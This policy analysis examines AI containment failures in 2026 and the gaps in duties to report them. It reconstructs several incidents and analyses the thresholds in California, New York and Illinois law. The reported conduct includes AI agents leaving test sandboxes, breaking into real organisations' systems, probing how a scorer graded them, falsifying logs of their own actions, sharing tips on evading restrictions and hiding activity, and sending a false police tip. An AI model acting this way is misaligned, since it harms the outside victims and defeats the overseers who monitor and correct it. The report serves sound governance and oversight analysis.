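# The missing duty to report AI containment failures and what it means for regulators and insurers

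## What a containment failure is and what a duty to report one consists of

The companies that train the most capable AI models test them inside closed computing environments. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others disclosed that models under test had left those environments and broken into the systems of real organisations, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. When a company has published no such incident, a regulator, insurer or customer cannot tell from that alone whether it had none or had several and stayed silent. Unless a law obliges companies to report these incidents, a company that had none has no easy way to show that its clean record is real.

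A containment failure can also go unreported because nobody looked for it. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that once OpenAI's case was public, developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed before. Johnson writes that many of the companies' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of escapes may have occurred that summer, though this is conjecture rather than a count.

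### The terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier developer, or lab, is a company that trains such models. Each law sets its own threshold for who counts as a frontier developer. An agent is a model connected to software tools that let it run code, open web pages or send messages to pursue a goal without a person approving each step.

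A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep a model under test away from outside systems, usually by denying it internet access. Labs use sandboxes mainly for capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do at its best rather than how it behaves with ordinary customers, so testers often remove safeguards. Protecting outside systems then depends mostly on the sandbox. The summer's best-known case, the breach of the AI company Hugging Face, arose from such a test at OpenAI. Researchers had switched off the filters that block high-risk cyber activity in the public product, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) recount in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*.

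Internal use means a developer's own use of a model, whether or not the public can buy it. It includes evaluating the model and using it to write the company's code or run its experiments. Arnold and Llerena expect the models that labs run internally to be usually more capable than the ones they sell, and sometimes to run with fewer safeguards. A reporting law that covers only released products therefore misses the models outsiders know least about.

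A containment failure is an event in which an AI system acts outside the boundary its developer set for a test or task, whether the model broke the boundary or people built it wrongly. The boundary may be physical, such as a missing network connection, or a written limit on which files the system may access. An event can be a containment failure even if it harms nobody.

### Neighbouring events

A containment failure occurs if, for example, a lab tests an agent on a practice copy of a bank's website and the agent leaves the copy and starts working on a real bank's servers without being told to. Several other kinds of events make similar headlines but have different causes.

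- In a conventional cyberattack, people attack a computer system. A criminal gang breaks into the lab's payroll database; the lab's models play no part.
- In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to drop its own restrictions. A teenager talks a public chatbot into giving instructions that its developer trained it to refuse.
- With an injected instruction, a stranger plants a command where an agent will read it. An agent summarising web pages comes upon hidden text telling it to forward its user's mail, and forwards the mail.
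- In a theft of model weights, someone takes the file of numbers that makes up the trained model. An employee copies it to a drive and sells it.
- In human misuse, the agent does what its user wants and the user wants something bad. A fraudster orders ten thousand fake invoices and gets them.

All five involve a person who set out to do the wrong thing, but a containment failure can happen without one. In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) contrasts cyber incidents, in which a system or information is the target, with containment failures, in which the AI system is the source.

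The two can coincide. When the agent in the example enters the bank, the lab has had a containment failure and the bank has had a break-in. Data-breach laws put their duties on the company that suffers the breach, so the event can require the bank to notify people without requiring anything of the lab whose agent broke in.

### Broken boundaries and badly built ones

A model can escape a sandbox that works as designed, or it can get out through a gap that was there from the start, such as an internet connection an engineer left open. Thallam (2026) argues in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* that the recent failures were of the second kind, caused by faulty test environments that years-old cybersecurity standards would have prevented rather than by models outsmarting their developers. The OpenAI case fits that description less neatly because, according to Arnold and Llerena, the models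 bypassed restrictions that were in place. But Arnold and Llerena also list the quality of the sandbox among the things outsiders did not know in July, and ask whether OpenAI had failed to secure it properly.

That uncertainty is a good reason for counting both kinds. Nobody can tell which kind has happened without an investigation, and if the duty covered only models that defeat sound defences, the lab would be classifying its own event with an obvious interest in the answer. The company whose systems were entered has to remove the same intruder either way. Insurers and customers also have reason to care about both what a broken boundary shows about the model's abilities and what a badly built one shows about the lab's competence. If Thallam is right, the argument for reporting is stronger, because shared reports could stop a mistake that several labs make independently. Thallam also suggests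 that Congress could set up an incident-reporting regime.

### Control incidents and near misses

The US government now has its own terms for these events. On 16 October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, the federal standards body), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued voluntary guidance for organisations that train or evaluate advanced agents. The guidance uses the term "super intelligence" (SI), the Trump administration's name for AI in general.

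NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines an SI control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". An operator imposes these measures to set the scope of a task or to ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the action. According to a footnote, an action therefore counts as instructed if the agent is following an injected instruction or if someone deliberately built a hidden behaviour into the model. The agencies do not treat such actions as the primary cause of a control incident.

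The word "implicit" widens the definition considerably. An agent that writes to the police can cause a control incident even if the lab never thought to forbid it. The event does not have to involve hacking. The agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions, unauthorised contact with outside parties, unauthorised control of physical machinery, and the exploitation of a misconfiguration caused by human error.

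Most containment failures will be control incidents. The federal definition of a control incident covers agents that any operator runs, not only those a developer tests, but it excludes insignificant actions and instructed ones. For example, a tester who types the wrong address into a task and so sends the agent against a real company has arguably instructed it to go there. That event would fall outside the federal definition but would still be a containment failure.

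The same document defines a control near miss as an occurrence that did not result in a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. For example, engineers might discover after a week of testing that the sandbox had an open connection throughout, but that the agent never used it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) instead defines a near miss as an event that could have caused harm but did not. An agent that roams its developer's internal network without damaging anything is therefore a control incident under the federal agencies' definition but a near miss under Wei and Heim's. A proposal to "include near misses" can be a large or modest change, depending on which definition it uses.

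The agencies say that a control incident "may or may not affect an external party". One reason to include incidents that affect no one outside is that the outcome often depends on luck. An agent that escapes a sandbox may reach a hospital's servers or an empty test machine, depending on what is outside, and containment has failed in both cases. According to the guidance, near misses deserve attention because they may expose weaknesses in the controls. Hoefer adds that an accident shows what failed once, while a series of close calls can show which safeguards fail repeatedly, which ones catch the problem, and which alarming-looking behaviours rarely have serious consequences. Arnold and Llerena argue that if labs report only events with mass casualties or enormous damage, governments will learn from the reports only what everyone already knows.

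The guidance is broad and gives no scale for "significant." The agencies leave severity scores to future work and say that some of their practices may apply only to more serious incidents. Two labs could therefore in good faith count very different numbers of incidents from the same logs. The NSA (2026) added to the ambiguity four days later with a less carefully worded press release, which described control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. An agent that switched off a monitor inside the lab would seem to fit the guidance but might not fit the press release.

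### The seven parts of a reporting duty

A reporting duty is a legal obligation to tell a named authority about a defined event within a set time. Healey (2026) argues in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* that governments should start with the decisions a report is meant to inform, because those decisions determine its deadline and contents. Every reporting duty has seven parts, and a containment failure can go unreported because of a gap in any of them. In a hypothetical case, an agent under test enters a hotel chain's booking system on 1 March. An engineer reading old logs notices on 10 April, and the lab's lawyers conclude on 24 April that the event was serious.

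1. Who must report. Laws tend to bind developers above a certain size, and one law may use several thresholds. Tests complicate matters because labs hire outside firms to run some of them. If the contractor built the sandbox and the contractor's engineer finds the hotel's name in the logs, the law has to settle whether the contractor must speak, or the lab, or both.

2. What triggers the duty. A trigger can rest on harm, on a kind of behaviour such as deceiving the developer, or on the bare fact that a control failed. The hotel case meets the last of these on 1 March and may never meet a harm trigger at all. Arnold and Llerena object to triggers that presuppose a finding of deception or of raised risk, because such findings take an investigation, and the report is supposed to supply the facts for one.

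3. When the clock starts. It could start on any of the three dates in the example. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's rules for public companies it starts at the equivalent of 24 April, when the company determines that a cybersecurity incident is material to investors, as Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* A clock that runs from discovery is stricter, but it still rewards poor monitoring: the lab that never reads its logs never has a deadline.

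4. How long it runs. California allows 15 days for most incidents and 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, while New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours from the beginning of 2027, according to Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*. Short periods help whoever has to stop an intrusion in progress. They also take engineers away from the repair, which is why Arnold and Llerena would accept a bare notice first in such cases and a full account later.

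5. Who receives the report. An agency without technical staff or legal powers can do little with it. Several agencies with separate forms create another problem, familiar from ordinary cybersecurity: of 22 US federal agencies with cyber reporting requirements, Healey notes, only three accept another agency's form.

6. What the report must contain, and who may read it. The state AI laws require little more than a date and a short summary. Such a report on the hotel case would not reveal how hard the sandbox was to leave, what the agent's instructions were, or that 40 days passed before anyone noticed. Fuller reports raise the stakes of readership. As Hoefer observes, a candid account of what failed and what engineers knew is as useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor as it is to the people trying to prevent the next failure.

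7. What happens to those who do not comply. California's law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. A fine deters only if someone can find out about the silence, and if the hotel chain never notices its visitor, the lab may be the only party that knows. Penalties can also work against candour. Wei and Heim, who studied reporting in nine safety-critical industries, found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, since reporters who fear punishment hold back.

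### Telling an authority, a victim and the public

Reporting in this sense differs from notifying an affected party and from publishing, though news coverage often conflates the three. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, describes incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated government body. Notifying an affected party means telling the hotel chain, which needs to know quickly and in detail so that it can check its systems, while publishing means telling everyone. The October guidance also has a separate practice for each.

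A lab can do any one of them without the others. Fischer and Presta report, for example, that Google took nearly two months to tell the public about a test in which its Gemini model entered three companies' systems, and did so only when a newspaper asked for comment. A confidential report would let the authority that received it tell apart the two silent companies in the opening example, but insurers, customers and rival labs would know no more than before.

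### How far the existing duties reach

Some duties to report exist, and more begin in January 2027, but most known containment failures either fall outside these duties or are disputed cases. No US federal law clearly requires a lab to report such a failure. California, New York and Illinois define a reportable "critical safety incident" in essentially the same way, and Fischer and Presta judge that no breakout had clearly met that definition by late November 2026. California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet it, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI.

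The law is less settled in Europe. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents", and OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office of the breach. The office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, but it remains unclear whether OpenAI had to report the breach at all. According to GovAI, what the public knows about the recent cases comes from independent researchers, government evaluators, and disclosures by AI firms and the companies their agents had breached.

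## How the containment failures of 2026 came to light

The victim made the best-known case public. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, whose platform hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that an intruder had broken into part of its production systems and moved through them over a weekend. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the intruder as an autonomous AI agent and states that the company did not know which model was behind it. Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Five days after the announcement, OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible.

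Several of the year's other cases have the same gap, sometimes of months, between somebody noticing that something was wrong and anybody learning whose model did it. It helps to date the two discoveries separately.

### A victim that noticed

The intrusion ran from 9 to 13 July. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions, more than two-fifths of which took place on 11 July. On 26 August, OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its agents had obtained private data and had copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. In a technical report published the same day, OpenAI dated the break-in to production systems to 11 July and said its agents had run their own code on 41 production workers (the units that process users' datasets) and downloaded four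 private code repositories.

The lasting harm seems to have been modest. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets, though it had to rebuild machines and replace credentials. *The Courtesy Regime*, an August essay by harmoniousdiscourse, says the only customer data the agents accessed were five datasets related to the test they were trying to pass.

OpenAI was slow to recognise its part in the break-in. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's notice, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data had been affected. On 19 July a security alert pointed to odd activity inside OpenAI's research systems, and the next day investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them during its clean-up, and that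 it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence. OpenAI made its involvement public on 21 July.

In that first announcement, OpenAI (2026) credited its security team with discovering the anomalous activity internally. This is true of the alert on 19 July, but by then the intrusion had been over for six days and Hugging Face had already made it public. By OpenAI's later account, the alert was set off by a separate burst of activity against OpenAI's own machines, which played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, the link to OpenAI might not have been found until someone at Hugging Face followed up the server name.

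OpenAI had earlier chances to respond. Its agents first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, during training, and an internal team saw instances of this at about that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the same cybersecurity test that later led the agents to Hugging Face, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software service. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. It explains that the people leading the July response did not understand what the agents had been doing together since May. About eight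 weeks passed between the first internal sighting and the day OpenAI linked its agents to a victim.

In an update on 28 July, OpenAI reported that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the same episode, plus "a few accounts" in other evaluations. It promised to notify the owners of the services but did not name the services in that update. There is no separate public timeline for the accounts entered in other evaluations.

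### The outside investigation

OpenAI then let outsiders examine the episode. No other lab had done so by the end of August, although Anthropic was discussing a similar review. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff together with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI had planned on two days but invited the investigators back twice and gave them more data each time.

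Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had intended to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had said in July that the models went to Hugging Face to get the solutions to their test. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents were mostly trying to find out how the test scored them, because they had already worked out answers but wrongly suspected that the scorer would reject them.

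The investigators acknowledge that their investigation had limits. OpenAI set the period in scope, 26 June to 13 July. It could also redact non-public information, though according to the report, except where noted, it removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The investigators write that they knew a report might discourage other labs from inviting anyone in, and that this affected some judgement calls in the drafting, but they stand by their conclusions.

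Two of the limits affect how cases come to light. Agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. All the falsification they saw was small in scale, but it matters because labs search transcripts when they look for old incidents. The investigation also excluded May and most of June, when, it later emerged, other OpenAI agents had been active on outside websites.

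### Looking back through old tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On Thursday 23 July it stopped all its cybersecurity tests and began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found six runs in which a model had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. That is about one run in 23,500, which helps explain why nobody had come across them by chance.

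Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which AI models reached real systems. In the one Anthropic considers most serious in its impact, Claude Opus 4.7 took a company's credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software on a public registry. The software stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, whose credentials the model took and used to gain further access. In the third, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

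The earliest of these events dates to April, so it went unnoticed in the logs for 12 to 16 weeks. Anthropic sent notices to the three organisations on Monday 27 July and published on 30 July. Two replied, and neither had detected anything. Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. The registry's own defences had removed the malicious software, but the removal did not lead anyone to trace it to Anthropic.

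Anthropic attributes all three cases to a misunderstanding with Irregular, a company that builds and helps run such tests. Both companies believed that the machines had no internet connection, and the models were told the same. Anthropic calls this closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model. That is a fair reading, though Anthropic concedes that Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real. Reading the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly would have exposed the problem sooner, and Anthropic admits that neither company did so.

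The search then spread to the contractor's other clients. On 29 July, two days after Anthropic's notice, Irregular told OpenAI that one of its models had also broken into a real website from a wrongly connected test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on 4 August but did not name the site or date the intrusion. Irregular had found no impact beyond the site's own data, though its audit was still under way. This case probably came to light because Anthropic had gone looking, although neither company says so explicitly. If so, one victim's notice on 16 July led to the discovery of intrusions at four more organisations within two weeks.

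### A government tester's alarm

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of its test systems. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert. They briefed the National Cyber Security Centre later that day, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm.

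The test consisted of 122 runs across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions, in 10 of those runs, in which agents went beyond the test's scope and targeted real people or organisations between 25 and 28 July. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a publicly used open-source project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it considers that several cases came close and that harm was avoided because someone was vigilant.

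AISI's report identifies Anthropic's Mythos 5 as the model behind 17 of the 19 actions. OpenAI, which heard from AISI on 3 August, wrote the next day that two actions involved its GPT-5.6 Sol and that the others came from "another lab". harmoniousdiscourse took this to mean that the other lab had not been named, and based part of an argument on that mistake. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK AI Tests Trigger Real-World Cyber Actions* dates AISI's announcement to 4 August, the same day as OpenAI's post.

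AISI stresses that no agent escaped from a sandbox, because it had deliberately given the agents internet access. This report still counts the case as a containment failure because the agents acted outside the limits of the task. AISI had set those limits but not made them clear, and it had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. AISI also acknowledges that general security monitoring caught the activity after the fact, and that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. The activity was discovered within three days of the first action. No developer's own monitoring found a failure as quickly in any case whose dates are known.

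### Outsiders reading the open web

OpenAI did not announce the two cases that took longest to come to light. Both began in May, in the weeks when its agents were first reaching the internet.

DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone may edit, had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. Agents first tried to edit a group of German wikis on 11 May and first succeeded on 24 May, according to tbreak, a technology site. Through June they used DseWiki as a noticeboard for answers to their tasks and advice on getting round restrictions and hiding what they did. The site's moderator started deleting pages that month, and the agents made backups. Seetharaman and Satter broke the story for Reuters on 4 September in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. They credited a group of independent researchers that included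 Sydney Von Arx of the non-profit Nightingale and Cormac Slade Byrd. The group had found more than 15,000 edits in late August while searching the web for unauthorised agents.

The damage to the wiki was mostly clutter, though the researchers also found attempts to tamper with the site itself. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London called that attempted hacking, and OpenAI disputed the description.

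Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki episode for weeks and kept it quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face. Four people described resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers, to a wider investigation. OpenAI called the claim about its lawyers false. It also argued that the wiki had nothing to do with Hugging Face and so did not belong in that report. That justifies leaving it out of the report, but OpenAI had published a separate post about unrelated incidents on 4 August, so it had another place to disclose the episode. The server logs give the sources' account some support, because the researchers saw repeated visits to the site by OpenAI employees after the episode.

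On 5 September OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised that within weeks it would have a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Four days later, Satter and Seetharaman reported in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that researchers had found more than ten other websites the agents had used in the same way. The wiki's host told the reporters that OpenAI had not been in touch.

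The second of these cases did more harm, and its victim noticed it at once. RubyGems is the public repository from which programmers install add-ons for the Ruby language. On Monday 11 May, somebody began flooding it with malicious packages. Risky Bulletin's *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff* covered the attack that week as ordinary cybercrime news. New users could not register for about four days, according to a passage from The Hacker News in Slashdot's *Malicious OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign* (2026). The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026) reports that the number of malicious packages eventually passed 2,000 and that the attackers also ran code on the servers of RubyDoc, a documentation site.

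Nobody publicly connected the RubyGems attack with OpenAI until September, when Von Arx and two of the three others who wrote the wiki report published a second report. Willison (2026) reviews their evidence in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*. Many packages had the letters "oai" in a name or address, and the code looked machine-written. Willison was most persuaded by the fact that the packages targeted the same kind of files as the wiki agents, in similar ways. OpenAI had by then confirmed that the wiki agents were its own. This evidence is circumstantial, but much stronger than the "oai" names alone. Much of what the agents collected was public material from British government websites. They also tried to steal the keys that control users' accounts, and it is unclear whether they succeeded.

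*OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputed part of the account, saying the tasks were benign. That may well be right, and it does not contradict the researchers, because an agent given a harmless request for public documents can still attack whatever blocks its access. OpenAI was still investigating on 15 September, according to *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (Kovacs, 2026). The researchers say that OpenAI had not told RubyGems about the attack before they published. Willison thinks that either OpenAI could not find the attack in its own logs, even after the Hugging Face and wiki incidents, or it knew and chose not to disclose it. The available evidence does not establish which explanation is correct.

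### Google, Meta and cases with few dates

Google's Gemini case became public by yet another route, the newspaper enquiry that Fischer and Presta describe.

In Australia, the notice about an incident at the Medicare statistics portal came after about a month and went to a general inbox. This counts as notification, but only loosely, because the sender can't count on a security team reading a general inbox promptly. Two Anthropic cases concern messages to public authorities, one involving 20 visa applications and the other a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The table below omits both because their dates are missing.

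Meta's disclosures are the hardest to establish. Johnson lists Meta among the companies that reported intrusions during the summer, but harmoniousdiscourse could find no such disclosure from it as of early August. Both could be right if Meta reported an intrusion later. The firmer record predates the summer's revelations. In May METR published its *Frontier Risk Report*, which drew on non-public information that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had shared about agents they used internally. According to The Decoder, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including some sandbox escapes. That total covers all four companies and does not show how many incidents were Meta's, so Meta too has no row in the table.

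### The delays

The table gives the first known date of each event. A dash marks a date that the accounts above do not supply.

| Case | Event | Discovery | Notice to affected party | Publication | Brought to light by | First event to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models, Hugging Face | 9–13 July | Victim: 13–16 July; OpenAI's link: 20 July | 20 July | Victim: 16 July; OpenAI: 21 July | Victim | 7 days (victim), 12 days (OpenAI) |
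| Claude models, three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | Anthropic's own review | 13 to 17 weeks for the earliest |
| OpenAI model, website in Irregular's test | — | OpenAI told 29 July | By 4 August | 4 August | Test contractor | — |
| Claude and OpenAI models, UK test | 25–28 July | 28 July | GitHub: by 4 August | 4 August | Government tester | 10 days |
| OpenAI agents, DseWiki | From 24 May | Moderator deleting pages: June; researchers: late August; OpenAI: "weeks" before 4 September, per Reuters' sources | None by 9 September, per host | 4 September | Outside researchers | 103 days |
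| OpenAI agents, RubyGems | From 11 May | Attack: by 12 May; link to OpenAI: September | None before the report, per researchers | Attack: 12 May; link: by 12 September | Outside researchers | About 124 days to the link |
| Gemini, three companies | — | — | — | After a newspaper's question | Newspaper | Nearly two months |
| Medicare statistics portal | — | — | After about a month | — | — | — |

In August, harmoniousdiscourse sorted containment failures by who had brought them to light: the victim, an outside researcher, an evaluator or the developer. Google's case adds a fifth route, the press. Of the seven cases with a known route, Anthropic's is the only one in which the developer found the event itself and published before anyone outside had raised it. Anthropic was looking because of what had happened at OpenAI.

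How quickly a failure came to light depended largely on whether anyone was watching at the time. Hugging Face and AISI both had monitoring that raised an alarm within days, and both cases were public within two weeks of the first event. Failures found only when someone later searched old logs or web pages took three months or more to discover.

Labs could publish within days of learning about a failure. OpenAI published one day after linking its agents to Hugging Face and six days after hearing from Irregular, and Anthropic published six days after finding its three cases. Most of the delay in those cases therefore came before the lab knew. But if Reuters' sources are right, OpenAI knew about the wiki case for at least some weeks without disclosing it. The same may be true of Google during its two-month delay, but without a discovery date we can't tell how much of that time passed before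 Google knew.

RubyGems had the longest delay between noticing an event and learning its source. Its maintainers saw the attack by its second day but didn't learn who was probably behind it for four months. Hugging Face learned the source less than a week after its notice. In June, the wiki's moderator was deleting pages without knowing, as far as anyone has reported, whose agents were writing them. In each case, the lab had, or could have had, records that would have identified the source.

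One disclosure also tended to lead to another, both inside and outside the labs. The wiki report gave its authors a pattern to compare with the RubyGems packages. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who kept finding new sites in the days after the wiki report appeared. The summer's cases cluster in late July and early September partly because that is when people started looking, so their timing is a poor guide to when failures happen.

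The table's eight rows are too few to support an average, and they include only cases that somebody found, so the table cannot show how many remain unknown. It is also likely to miss recent events that are slow to surface. For example, an event on 15 August 2026 would not become public until 17 December if it took as long to surface as the RubyGems link.

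## State laws in California, New York and Illinois and their harm thresholds

Three states have passed laws requiring frontier developers to report safety incidents, but only California's was in force when the failures of 2026 happened. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. The reporting duties in New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) begin in January 2027. All three laws apply to the same kind of event, a "critical safety incident", so an event that falls outside California's definition also falls outside the other two.

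### Four kinds of critical safety incident

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the final bill, lists four kinds of event that a developer must report:

- Stolen or altered weights: someone gets at a frontier model's weights without authority, and death or bodily injury results.
- Catastrophe: a catastrophic risk, which the law defines separately, becomes real and does harm.
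- Loss of control: a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- Deception: a frontier model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get round the safeguards or monitoring that the developer has in place. It must do so outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

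Only the deception category can apply before anyone has come to harm.

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evades the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count towards the $1 billion. The definition also excludes risks from information that was already publicly accessible in similar form, and from lawful activity of the federal government.

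The common shorthand for these thresholds, "50 deaths or a billion dollars", is wrong for two of the categories. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, applied those figures to loss of control at a hearing on 10 August 2026, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Under the bill's text, one injured person is enough if the loss of control caused the injury, but financial damage never triggers the loss-of-control category, however large it is. If an agent escaped a test and wiped a shipping company's records, costing the company $900 million but hurting nobody, the developer would not have to report this unless the deception category applied. Two unconnected incidents of $600 million each would also not add up to a catastrophe.

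No account of the 2026 failures mentions an injury or damage close to a billion dollars, so whether the state laws cover those failures depends on the deception category.

### The Hugging Face breach, element by element

Arnold and Llerena analyzed the deception category in July, within days of OpenAI's announcement. They found each element debatable and doubted that the breach met them all. Some of the evidence they lacked has since come out and changes part of the analysis.

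Nobody seems to dispute that the models were frontier models. One of them was unreleased, but that makes no difference, because the law covers a developer once it starts training such a model and requires any report to state whether the incident arose from internal use.

It is harder to say whether the models used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. It can be argued that they did, because they got past restrictions OpenAI had placed on them and tried to complete its test with stolen information. But they may simply have used every means available, and defeating a control doesn't necessarily involve deceiving its owner. Arnold and Llerena noted that public reporting did not yet show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The falsified records that Wijk and colleagues found in August make deception considerably easier to argue, but they don't settle the question, because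 the falsification was small in scale and the law requires deception that serves to subvert controls or monitoring.

There are two incompatible readings of the exclusion for evaluations. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. On that view, testing a model's hacking ability with the safeguards switched off invites it to break through any barrier it meets, and the developer should not have to report that it did. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly. OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking on a set task in a closed environment, so it was not designed to elicit deception of OpenAI or an attack on an uninvolved company. Their reading fits the wording better, because "this behavior" refers back to the deceptive techniques. KQED's reading would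 exempt most containment failures that happen during tests, while Arnold and Llerena's would exempt only tests of deception itself.

Arnold and Llerena think the last element, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to satisfy. The breach did little financial damage and injured nobody, far short of mass casualties. Autonomous hacking makes the possible consequences of a model's actions more serious, but so do most improvements in AI models, and a developer might have to report every advance if that were enough. The strongest counterargument is that OpenAI's agents carried out an unsupervised cyberattack and evaded the developer's control, which are two of the three routes to catastrophe in the definition of catastrophic risk. The law also requires only that the event demonstrate an increased risk, not that it cause any of the harm. But the definition gives no baseline for measuring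 the increase and no threshold for when it becomes material.

An event must also meet every element to be reportable. Suppose, for example, that a lawyer thinks each of the three disputed elements is 60% likely to be met and treats them as independent. The chance that all three are met is then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. An event can therefore be likely to meet each element and still probably not be reportable.

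A developer that is unsure whether an incident qualifies also has little reason to report it. The statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, requires a report to explain why the incident qualifies. To report under the deception category, OpenAI would have had to write that its model had deceived it in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nothing it published required it to concede either the deception or the greater risk.

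### California's answer

Jonathan Snow, deputy director for homeland security at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which receives the reports, gave the state's view at the 10 August hearing. Bauer-Kahan asked him whether any reports had come in through the office's portal. Snow said that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents, and then that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold". Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported his statement in September, along with reactions from the governor's office and others.

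Snow did not say which element the breach had failed to meet. He spoke more than two weeks before OpenAI published its technical report, so he cannot have relied on the published version. OpenAI's witness at the same hearing, John Lindsay, was more cautious. Asked about loss of control, he said he could not give a categorical legal classification until the company had finished investigating.

Snow's conclusion is defensible, mainly because of the risk element, but it is not final. Cal OES collects the reports, while the state's Attorney General enforces the penalties, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the breach, Mission Local reports. A court could also interpret the deception category differently from either office.

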